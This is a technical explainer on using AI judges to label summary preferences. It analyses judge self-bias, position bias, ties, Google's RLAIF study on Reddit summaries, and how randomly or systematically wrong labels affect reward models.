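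Judges don't always favour their own work. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than other judges did, while Llama-3.1-70B rated its own lower. *Play Favorites* (2025) also estimated a positive self-bias for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models, and a negative one for Llama 3 8B. It found no preference among Llama and Mistral judges for other models in their own family. The self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which suggests that it matters mainly when scores are close.

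*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests one possible cause of family preference by recording the probability each judge assigns to each text. If judges favour text to which they assign a high probability, models from the judge's own family would benefit because they write similarly to it.

For preference labels, the risk from a judge's bias towards a summariser's style depends on whether that summariser wrote both summaries. If it did, the bias raises both scores and mostly cancels out. If the summaries come from two models and one is related to the judge, the bias can decide the label. In a small check by Tamber and colleagues, such bias made little difference to factuality judgements. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged unsupported statements in 29 responses from o3-mini and 31 of its own, while o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini first.

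### From single summaries to pairs

The benchmark scores measure verdicts on one text at a time, but a preference label depends on two texts. GPT-5's rates on VeriGray are a plausible starting point for estimating how often such labels are right. A judge with those rates would pass 78% of factual four-sentence summaries, as calculated above. If one of the four sentences were unsupported, the judge would reject the summary with probability $1 - 0.29 \times 0.94^3$, or 76%, though sometimes only because it wrongly flagged a different sentence. Suppose, then, that a judge is right 75% of the time on both good and bad summaries, that its errors are independent, and that it prefers a summary it passes to one it rejects.

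On a pair with one good and one bad summary, three things can happen:

- The judge is right about both, with probability $0.75 \times 0.75$, or 56.25%. The label is correct.
- It is wrong about both, with probability $0.25 \times 0.25$, or 6.25%. The label is reversed.
- It is right about one and wrong about the other, with probability 37.5%. Both summaries get the same verdict, so the pair is a tie.

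If the developer drops ties, 62.5% of these pairs get a label, and 90% of the labels are correct, which looks much better than 75%. But when both summaries are good, the judge passes one and rejects the other with probability $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25$, or 37.5%, so the pair gets a preference label even though the summaries don't differ in factuality.

How much this matters depends on how many summaries are bad. Take 1,000 pairs from a summariser that gets one summary in five wrong, independently of the others. On average, 320 pairs have one good and one bad summary, 640 have two good ones and 40 have two bad ones. The mixed pairs yield 180 correct labels and 20 reversed ones. The other 680 pairs yield 255 labels, of which 240 are on pairs with two good summaries. More than half of the 455 labels therefore come from pairs in which both summaries are factual or both are not. (Two bad summaries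 can still differ in how many errors they contain, but a judge that only passes or rejects doesn't use that.)

Ties explain why labels can be 90% correct when the judge is right only 75% of the time. Let $s$ be the share of good summaries the judge passes and $r$ the share of bad ones it rejects. If the developer breaks ties with a coin flip, the chance of a correct label on a mixed pair is

$$sr + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(1-r) + (1-s)r\big] = \frac{s+r}{2}$$

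which is exactly the judge's balanced accuracy. With $s = r = 0.75$, the figure is 75% again. The gain to 90% comes from throwing away the pairs on which the judge's verdicts don't separate the summaries.

Because of this, a lenient judge can produce better labels than its balanced accuracy suggests. DeepSeek-V3's balanced accuracy on VeriGray is 60.4%. If it labelled pairs of one-sentence summaries with the same error rates, it would give a correct label to 21.2% of mixed pairs (one good summary and one bad) and a reversed label to 0.4%. The rest would be ties, so about 98% of its untied labels on mixed pairs would be correct. When both summaries were good, it would rank one above the other only 1% of the time. GPT-5 would label 67% of mixed pairs correctly, and about 97% of its untied labels on them would be correct, but it would rank one summary above the other in 11% of pairs where both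 were good. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek-V3's false-alarm rate is based on about seven sentences.

None of this applies directly to a judge that reads both summaries together and picks one. Such a judge can detect that the two give different costs and look up the right one, which may make it more accurate than two separate verdicts. Thakur and colleagues cite research that found language models better at comparing texts than at scoring them individually. But a judge that must always pick a winner will do so even when the two summaries are equally factual.

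### When errors are not independent

Two summaries of one article share a source and usually much of their content, so a judge's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between being wrong about one summary and being wrong about the other. For a judge that is right 75% of the time on each, the chance of being right about both is $0.5625 + 0.1875\rho$, the chance of being wrong about both is $0.0625 + 0.1875\rho$, and the chance of one error is $0.375(1-\rho)$. On a mixed pair this gives:

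| Correlation of errors | Correct label | Reversed label | Tie | Untied labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 56% | 6% | 38% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 16% | 19% | 81% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Misreading the article raises the correlation. If a judge misreads the library article's £340,000 as £430,000, it rejects the summary with the right cost and passes the one with the wrong cost, so it is wrong about both and reverses the label.

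When a judge is too lenient or too strict about a whole article, the correlation on mixed pairs falls. For example, a judge that accepts anything about an unfamiliar subject passes both summaries. It is right about the good one and wrong about the bad one, so the pair is a tie, and the developer loses a label but doesn't train on a wrong one. Uniform leniency or strictness also helps when both summaries are good, because the judge tends to be right about both or wrong about both. With a correlation of 0.5 on such pairs, it wrongly rates one above the other 19% of the time instead of 37.5%. If the developer breaks ties with coin flips, accuracy on mixed pairs is 75% in every row of the table, whatever the correlation.

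Errors can also follow a pattern across pairs. If the judge tends to reject summaries that combine facts from several passages, many of the 255 labels on evenly matched pairs will favour summaries that stay close to one passage.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. When given FaithJudge's annotated examples, Qwen-2.5 72B, Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% on FaithBench. If their errors were independent, and each judge was equally accurate on good and bad summaries, a majority vote would be right about 86% of the time. The actual vote reached 80.7%, only slightly better than GPT-4o alone, so the three judges probably made many mistakes on the same summaries.

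## Google's test of AI labels on Reddit summaries

Lee and colleagues trained one summariser on human labels and another on AI labels, then had people compare their summaries. An earlier project had trained a chat assistant on a mixture of human and AI preferences, so it couldn't show whether AI preferences could replace human ones. The study came out in 2023 and was formally published in 2024. Later researchers treat its procedure as the conventional form of RLAIF.

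The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model from 2023. The reward models and summarisers started from PaLM 2 Extra Small, a much smaller model in the same family. The training pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues, who had collected about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The baseline was a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, and every summariser in the study began as a copy of it.

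### Prompting the judge

The judge's verdict is the pair of probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token after the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts. With the short instructions, the judge only has to pick the better summary. The detailed instructions first define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the judge then has to pick the summary that does best on all four. They define an accurate summary as one that "doesn't say things that aren't in the article", doesn't mix up people and isn't misleading.

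They also tested having the judge write out its reasoning first, which takes two calls. The first prompt ends by asking the judge for a short explanation of which summary is better. The second adds this explanation to the original material and ends with "Preferred Summary=", and they take the two probabilities from the judge's response to this second prompt. Judging each pair in both orders therefore takes four calls, which they estimate still costs less than a tenth as much as a human label.

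This is the judge agreement for each prompt, in per cent:

| Instructions | Worked examples in the prompt | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| Short | 1 | 76.0 | – |
| Short | 2 | 75.7 | – |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4 | 78.0 |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8 | – |

Detailed instructions and written reasoning each helped a little. Worked examples didn't help, and including eight of them lowered the score by more than seven points. To check that they hadn't chosen a bad example, Lee and colleagues ran the short one-example prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. They suggest that the judge could already do the task without examples, and that adding them interfered with its judgments.

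Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so its margin of error is about 1.4 points. Because the prompts used the same pairs, the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than this margin implies, but the smaller differences could still be due to chance.

Repeated sampling made the labels worse. The judge normally wrote its most probable rationale, but Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 rationales at random and averaging the resulting probabilities, a method that often helps with reasoning problems. Agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 (a low level of randomness) and to 72.8% at a temperature of 1. Four samples gave almost the same results as 16. Lee and colleagues guess that random sampling produces worse rationales, and averaging evidently didn't make up for this.

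### Position bias

Lee and colleagues measured position bias by showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it picked the same position twice, which meant it had chosen a different summary each time.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position picked twice | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | first (94%) |
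| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 56% | second (99%) |

The Large and Small judges were about equally consistent, so position bias explains little of the gap between them, but it could explain the whole drop from Small to Extra Small. If the final labels on the inconsistent pairs were no better than coin flips, Small must have been right on 80% of its other pairs and Extra Small on 79%.

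Averaging over both orders can do better than a coin flip, though. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why for a judge with a constant bias. Let $q$ be the log-odds that the judge would give summary A on its content alone, and $b$ the bonus for whichever summary comes first. The judge's actual log-odds for A are then

$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = q + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{A second}} = q - b$$

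Half the sum is $q$ and half the difference is $b$. With only one order, the developer knows $q + b$ but can't separate the two.

Lee and colleagues average probabilities instead of log-odds, which gives the same winner but a weaker label. Suppose the judge's log-odds for A would be $q = 1$ without position bias, and the bias adds $b = 2$ in favour of whichever summary comes first. The judge then gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.27 when it comes second, so it picks the first position both times. The average is 0.61, which still favours A, although an unbiased judge would have given 0.73. In general, $\sigma(q+b) + \sigma(q-b)$ is greater than 1 exactly when $q$ is positive, so a constant bias lowers the label's confidence without changing which summary it favours.

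This only works if the probabilities show how close the call was, and written reasoning may remove much of that information. Once the judge has written that Summary 1 is better, it will probably put nearly all its probability on "1". If it does so again when the summaries are swapped, the average is close to 0.5 and tiny differences decide the winner. Such averages do little harm when used as soft labels. Lee and colleagues don't report how extreme the probabilities were.

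Newer judges vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of general answers and got inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and 76.2% from Llama 3 8B. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on chat questions by how far the share of wins for the first position departs from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.038, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B by 0.192. On this scale, the PaLM 2 judges come out at about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.27, from largest to smallest. The best current judges therefore have much less position bias than PaLM 2 Large had, but a cheap one can have more. (The measure is lenient, since a judge that wavers equally in both directions scores zero.)

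Zhang and colleagues also found systematic order effects in language-model judgements of news summaries. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. A constant bonus $b$ would produce this pattern, because it changes the verdict only when it is larger than the difference in content. Two samples from one summariser are often that close. The same survey describes judges whose training rewards them for giving the same verdict in both orders.

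### How 78% compares with people

Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78.0% agreement rate with the 73% to 77% at which people agreed in Stiennon and colleagues' project, and conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. The comparison is biased in the judge's favour because Lee and colleagues calculated its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, while the human figures include close calls.

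Stiennon and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they set a high-confidence threshold for each labeller so that labels above it would agree with the researchers about 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues used fixed cut-offs, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that PaLM 2 Large was close to human level on these pairs or slightly below it. Human agreement also depends heavily on the pair, ranging from about 65% for the weakest labellers on two random samples from one trained summariser to about 85% for the best labellers on easy comparisons.

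### From labels to summarisers

The judge's errors reduced the reward model's accuracy more than they reduced the summariser's win rate, which is how often people preferred its summaries to the baseline's.

| Source of the labels | Judge agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
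| PaLM 2 Extra Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |

The reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human labels 79.3% of the time, whereas labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data. This is possible because a mistake by either labeller can make the two disagree. If each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and 72% agreement implies that $p$ is 0.83. A reward model that always picked the better summary would then match a single label 83% of the time, so 79.3% is close to the maximum by this rough estimate.

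The reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels was more accurate than the judge itself, 66.4% against 62.7%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues limited the judge's test to high-confidence pairs and mention no such filter for the reward model's. If the reward model's test included the harder pairs, its advantage was larger than these figures show. A likely reason for the advantage is that some of the judge's errors were random and cancelled out in training.

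Reward-model accuracy falls by 13 points from the top row of the table to the bottom, while the win rate falls by five points, or only two after correction for length. In a direct comparison, people preferred the summariser trained on the Large judge's labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time, or 47% after the same correction. Later experiments with deliberately wrong labels are a better way to find out why bad labels did so little harm.

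The length correction matters because people tend to favour longer summaries. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the summariser trained on AI labels, 161 from the one trained on human labels and 132 from the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the result at equal lengths. By this estimate, length accounts for at least half of each summariser's lead over the baseline. The lead of the summariser trained on the Large judge's labels shrinks from 21 points above an even split to nine. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression captures how length affects preference.

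The similar win rates also don't show that the two AI judges' labels were equally good. Lee and colleagues didn't have people compare the two summarisers trained with those labels against each other, and the difference between 71% and 68% has a p-value of 0.07, so it may be due to chance. The shared baseline was also weak, so all the trained summarisers could beat it by covering more of the post, even if they differed in other ways.

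Another AI judge helped choose the final summarisers. For each training run, Lee and colleagues took four saved versions that the reward model scored highly, had a language model compare their summaries with the baseline's, and read a dozen examples themselves before choosing a version. They also removed stray full stops and spaces from the ends of summaries before showing them to people. Summarisers trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels had both learned to add these, possibly because the reward models gave such summaries high scores.

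### The sensitivity test

Lee and colleagues tested whether better labels make better summarisers by training two summarisers on labels from the same judge, PaLM 2 Large, given different prompts. If so, a developer should choose the judge or prompt with the highest agreement.

| Prompt | Judge agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate over baseline | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
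| Short instructions | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |

In a direct comparison, people preferred the second summariser 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. So the prompt with higher judge agreement produced the better summariser, even though its reward model was less accurate.

One possible explanation is that the short prompt gave better labels overall. The agreement figures cover only the high-confidence pairs, while the reward models trained on every pair. The short prompt could have done worse on clear cases and better on close ones, which would explain why its reward model was more accurate. It wouldn't explain why people preferred the other summariser. That preference would require the reward models to differ in how well they scored the new summaries generated during reinforcement learning, which their accuracy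 on old pairs doesn't measure.

Chance is another explanation. Lee and colleagues report that 59% differs significantly from 50%, but their test accounts only for the choice of posts and raters, not for random variation between training runs, and they trained one summariser per prompt. The study gives some indication of how large that variation might be. In the main comparison, the summariser trained with detailed instructions and reasoning beat the baseline 71% of the time, while here the figure for that recipe is 67%. After length correction, the figures are 59% and 63%, so the gap reverses. Differences of four points can therefore arise with the same prompt, and the two prompts in the table also differ by four points.

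Lee and colleagues acknowledge that two summarisers are too few for a firm conclusion. But their test shows that ranking two sets of labels by reward-model accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by people's judgements of the final summaries, so a developer can't safely rely on reward-model accuracy to choose a judge.

### A rerun with newer models

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, used the same labelling prompts on the same Reddit data, with Llama 3.3 70B as judge. They trained summarisers from three newer models and compared the method with two alternatives. One gives the judge instructions picked at random from a set of human-written principles. The other has a model write one summary under instructions to do well and another under instructions to do badly, then labels the first as better without using a judge. The percentages below are for summarisation.

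| Labels | Reward-model accuracy (Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B) | Win rate over the untrained model (Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random principles | 67, 70 | 75, 79, 86 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning, both orders | 71, 82 | 80, 85, 90 |
| No judge | 72, 78 | 77, 81, 87 |

Comparing the top two rows is similar to the sensitivity test, because those methods differ only in how the judge labels the pairs. This time, the prompt that led to better summarisers also led to more accurate reward models, for every model tested. With Gemma 2B, the method without a judge produced a worse summariser than the method in the middle row but a slightly more accurate reward model, though a one-point difference in accuracy means little.

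These win rates are averages over five runs, so they depend less on chance than the Google figures. But GPT-4o judged the summaries, using a prompt that specified the same four qualities as the labelling prompt. A summariser trained to score well with one language model would probably score well with another, so this is weaker evidence than a human comparison. Lin and colleagues also report no correction for summary length.

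Lin and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate on pairs with lower human confidence scores, and took this to mean that hard pairs produce noisier labels. That is plausible, but it depends on what the scores, which run from 1 to 9, mean. Lin and colleagues treat 9 as certain and 1 as unsure. Lee and colleagues treat both ends as certain, which fits Stiennon and colleagues' description of the scale as showing how confident the labeller is that one summary or the other is better. If Lee and colleagues are right, scores of 2 and 8 mark equally clear pairs with opposite winners, and higher accuracy at 8 than at 2 would suggest that the judge favours one position.

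### Using the judge's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues also trained a summariser by direct RLAIF, their name for using a judge's ratings as the reward. To save computing, they used PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge, whose pairwise verdicts had agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Their short prompt described the judge as an expert rater and called for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). It did not define accuracy or call for written reasoning.

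People preferred this summariser to the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after correction for length. They also preferred it to the summariser trained through a reward model on the same judge's labels, by 60% to 40% (56% after correction). Lee and colleagues offer two reasons: training a reward model loses some of the judge's knowledge, and a reward model goes out of date as the summariser changes. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explains the result. The experiment also replaced a comparison with a score and changed the prompt, either of which could have helped. Judge agreement on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how useful a judge's scores will be as rewards.

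A judge that scores one summary at a time can't favour a summary for its position in a pair, but order can still affect its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges scoring answers against a rubric gave different scores when the rubric was reordered. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, reordering changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases. A developer who used one prompt throughout training would build such a bias into every reward. Shuffling the rubric's order would turn much of that bias into random error.

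### Preference and factuality

All the win rates above measure overall preference, not factuality. Even the judge's detailed instructions listed accuracy as only one of four criteria.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge reached a reasonable verdict for a false reason. In the post, a man worries about his girlfriend, who hasn't started college yet. Summary 1 says that he feels insecure "due to lack of college graduation". The judge preferred Summary 2, partly because it misread Summary 1 as saying that the girlfriend *has* graduated. Summary 1 is clumsy and slightly misleading, so Summary 2 may well be better. Measuring agreement with people counts such a label as correct despite the false reason, but a judge that misreads a summary this way could just as easily reject a factual one. The judge didn't make this mistake when the prompt included a worked example, although that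 prompt had lower agreement overall.

In another example, a post asks whether an adoption agency should pay for kittens that caught a parasite. One summary names the parasite as Giardia, which Lee and colleagues call a hallucination. In its most probable rationale, the judge nevertheless calls that summary accurate and prefers it. In a rationale sampled at a temperature of 1, the judge prefers the other summary and praises it for mentioning Giardia, though only the first summary does.

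A mistake like the wrong library cost appears in the study's own examples of good summaries. A teenager has bought a computer for 5000kr and a monitor for about 2000kr, and his mother wants him to return the computer. The summariser trained on AI labels wrote that he "bought a used gaming-PC for **7000kr**", which is wrong unless the monitor counts as part of the PC. Lee and colleagues put the figure in bold as an important detail missing from the baseline's summary, which gave no price. The summariser trained on human labels got both prices right, but it changed the mother's rule that he tell her before large purchases into a rule that he get her permission.

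Other examples favour AI labels. The summariser trained on human labels said one writer was 20, which the post didn't mention, and called another lazy, while the one trained on AI labels added neither detail. Lee and colleagues noticed several such cases, then ran a blind test in which people ranked the two summarisers' outputs on 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The rankings showed no significant difference between the two.

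A test with 70 examples could only have reliably detected a large difference in accuracy. If each example had produced a single winner on accuracy, one summariser would have needed to win 44 of the 70, or 63%, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. A summariser that was truly more accurate in 60% of cases would win that many only a little over a third of the time. The test also left out the baseline, so it couldn't show whether training on either kind of label had made the summaries more factual or less.

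## Reward models trained on deliberately wrong labels

In Google's test, people liked a summariser trained on a much weaker judge's labels almost as much as one trained on the stronger judge's. The test can't show why, because nobody knows which labels were wrong or whether the mistakes followed a pattern. Researchers can control both by reversing some labels in a trusted set and training on the result. Most of these experiments use dialogue or other tasks, and only one of those below uses summaries.

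### What random flips do to the reward

Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B with probability $p$, and each label then has a chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed. A label names A if people preferred A and the label survived, or if they preferred B and it flipped. The probability that a label names A is therefore

$$q = (1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p) = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)p$$

Suppose the original labels prefer summary A to summary B with probability $p > \tfrac12$, and each label is flipped at random with probability $\epsilon$. The flipped labels then prefer A with probability $q = (1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p)$, and with enough labels the reward model learns $q$ instead of $p$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, it learns 0.74. It still ranks A above B, as it would at any flip rate below one half, because $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\epsilon)(p - \tfrac12)$. At a flip rate of one half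 the labels contain no information, and above it the ranking reverses.

The gap between the two scores does shrink. Under the Bradley–Terry model it equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives these values for a flip rate of 20%:

| True preference for A | Learned preference | True gap | Learned gap | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
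| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Wrong labels shrink large reward gaps the most. However strongly people agree, the learned gap can't exceed $\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$, which is 1.39 here, so glaring faults lower the reward only a little more than fairly clear ones. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same shift for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, where the gap is between the summariser's implicit rewards.

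A smaller reward gap weakens training without misdirecting it. The best trade-off between reward and KL penalty depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, and the summariser stays closer to its starting model. A developer could undo most of this effect by lowering $\beta$, but not all of it, because large and small gaps shrink by different amounts. Poor labels could still lead to a good summariser in this way.

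### How many more labels it takes

With a limited number of labels, chance can put the wrong summary ahead. Take $n$ labels on pairs that pose the same choice, such as a right cost against a wrong one. If preferences are nearly even, the share of labels that name the better summary has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, and its expected lead over one half is $(1-2\epsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$. The lead, measured in standard errors, is therefore

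$$2\sqrt n\,(1-2\epsilon)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

To keep this constant as $\epsilon$ rises, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$. This requires 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. By this measure, 92,000 labels with a fifth of them flipped are equivalent to about 33,000 clean ones. The multiplier is larger for clear preferences (5.9 for $p = 0.9$ at a 20% flip rate), but those need so few labels that the increase hardly matters.

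Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a related result for models trained for a limited number of steps. They treat the model's internal representations of positive and negative examples as two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, test error stays near zero until the flip rate $\epsilon$ approaches one half. If they are less separated, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ measures cluster tightness.

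The experiments used simulated points and statements about AI personas, not summaries. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated more flipped labels on a persona trait whose positive and negative statements were far apart in its representations (a distance of 18.3) than on one where they were closer (5.1). Two summaries that differ in a single digit probably have very similar representations, so random flips might damage what a reward model learns about factuality before what it learns about style.

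### Errors that more labels don't fix

Labelling errors can also follow a pattern. The Harwick article says that the council voted on Tuesday. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of summaries of articles like it. In 900 pairs, one summary gives the right cost and the other a wrong one. In the other 100, one summary gives the wrong day for the vote and the other gives no day.

Two hypothetical judges each label 90% of pairs correctly. The first knows which summary is better in every pair but reverses 10% of its labels at random. The second always gets costs right but never checks whether the day is right, and it prefers the fuller summary, so it picks the summary with the wrong day in all 100 pairs that contain one. This comparison assumes that each reward model has enough labels to learn whatever pattern they contain.

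| Judge | Correct labels | Reward model's accuracy on new labels from the same judge | Reward model's accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 10% at random | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Accepts any day | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The first reward model learns to prefer the right cost and to avoid the wrong day, because 90% of the labels on each kind of pair are correct. The second learns to prefer a summary that names the wrong day to one that names none. With 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000, all 10,000 pairs about days would still favour the wrong day, and the reward model would only become more confident in that preference. If both summaries named a day and only one was right, the judge would rate them equally. Breaking such ties by coin flip would teach the reward model not to penalise a wrong day.

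A developer who tests reward models only on held-out labels from the same judge that labelled the training data would choose the wrong one. The test measures how predictable the judge's labels are, and a judge that always makes the same mistake is more predictable than one that makes mistakes at random.

Software that looks for bad labels can also miss consistent errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a model's predictions. It flagged 6.1% of UltraFeedback, which a language model labelled, against 39.0% and 47.8% of two datasets labelled by people. The low figure suggests that the AI labels are consistent, but they could be consistently wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found only by manual inspection, months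 after release. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

### Swapped labels in dialogue data

Wu also ran one of the most detailed tests of random flips. It used HH-RLHF, a set of 160,800 training pairs in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

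| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost, in points | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

The average gap between the preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster than accuracy fell. It halved at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma, according to Wu's fitted curves. Wu treats the small loss of accuracy as a warning that developers won't notice the damage. But the flip formula also predicts a small loss, since most pairs keep their order.

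The formula fits the gaps less well. It predicts that the gap halves at a flip rate of 19% for pairs with $p = 0.9$ and at 25%, the highest rate for any pair, for nearly even pairs. DeBERTa's result is close to this, but Gemma's isn't, so something about how the larger model trains must have kept its gaps wide.

Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before any were deliberately swapped. The combined error rate is found by multiplying the factors $1-2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the original error rate in one factor and the share of labels swapped in the other. Swapping 16.3% of labels when 12.5% are already wrong therefore makes 24.7% wrong in all.

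Random label errors can produce a systematic error in the reward. As the labels become less informative, the reward model's scores increasingly follow the length of the reply. When 50% of the labels are wrong, and so contain no information, the ordinary correlation with length falls back to 0.15 because the scores bunch together. But the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, is 0.39, so the model still tends to rank longer replies higher. (Wu describes the change as a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but that compares two different kinds of correlation.) If summarisation reward models behave the same way, a judge with no bias towards length could still produce a summariser that writes too much.

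Wu then used these reward models to choose between texts. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the reply it scored highest, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the selected reply. Selection raised that score by 0.335 when the unswapped model chose, and by roughly zero when the model trained on 50% swaps chose. Every reward model's own scores rose as it had more replies to choose from, even those of the model that had learned nothing, so a rising reward during training is not evidence that the labels were good.

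This test didn't include training a language model on the rewards. It probably understates some of the harm, because the reward model used for scoring was also trained on HH-RLHF and would miss any fault it shared with the others, such as a preference for longer responses.

Google's reward models were 13 points less accurate when trained on its weakest judge's labels than when trained on human labels. That drop is nearly three times what DeBERTa lost when 30% of its training labels were swapped. The tasks and models differ, but the comparison suggests that some of that judge's errors were not random.

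### Getting the winner wrong, or only the strength

HelpSteer2 is a set of human comparisons of general assistant answers on a seven-point scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used it to test two kinds of label error. The first replaces a label with a random point on the scale. The second moves it one step up or down, and they call this kind systematic even though the direction is random. It can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a winner.

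They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a loss function that uses the whole scale, then tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of pairs with known answers. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Labels changed | RewardBench, one step | RewardBench, random point | RM-Bench, one step | RM-Bench, random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
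| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

Moving every label by one step did no clear harm. This suggests that when a developer converts a judge's scores into strengths of preference, modest errors in strength matter little if the judge picks the right winner.

If the true label names a winner, replacing it with a random point on the scale reverses the winner three times in seven, gives a tie once in seven and otherwise keeps the same winner. Replacing 25% of labels therefore reverses only about 11% of winners, and replacing 75% reverses about 32%. With 25% replaced, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues state that performance at this level matches the baseline. The fall could be due to chance, since the one-step results vary by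 3.8 points without any trend. The experiment also doesn't show that their loss function is unusually robust, because they didn't run an ordinary one on the same corrupted labels.

### When the chance of an error depends on the pair

Real judges make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Im and Li remark that their theorem should still apply if each example has its own error rate, with the average rate in place of $\epsilon$. That can only be right when the error rates don't depend on the content. For example, the judge that accepts any day has an average error rate of 10%, but its reward model never recovers.

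Wu compared two ways of choosing which 30% of labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the narrowest gaps in reward nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40% of DeBERTa's predictions on test pairs. Swapping those with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact and changed 23%, compared with 20% for random swaps. AI judges probably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so their errors are likely to be the more harmful kind.

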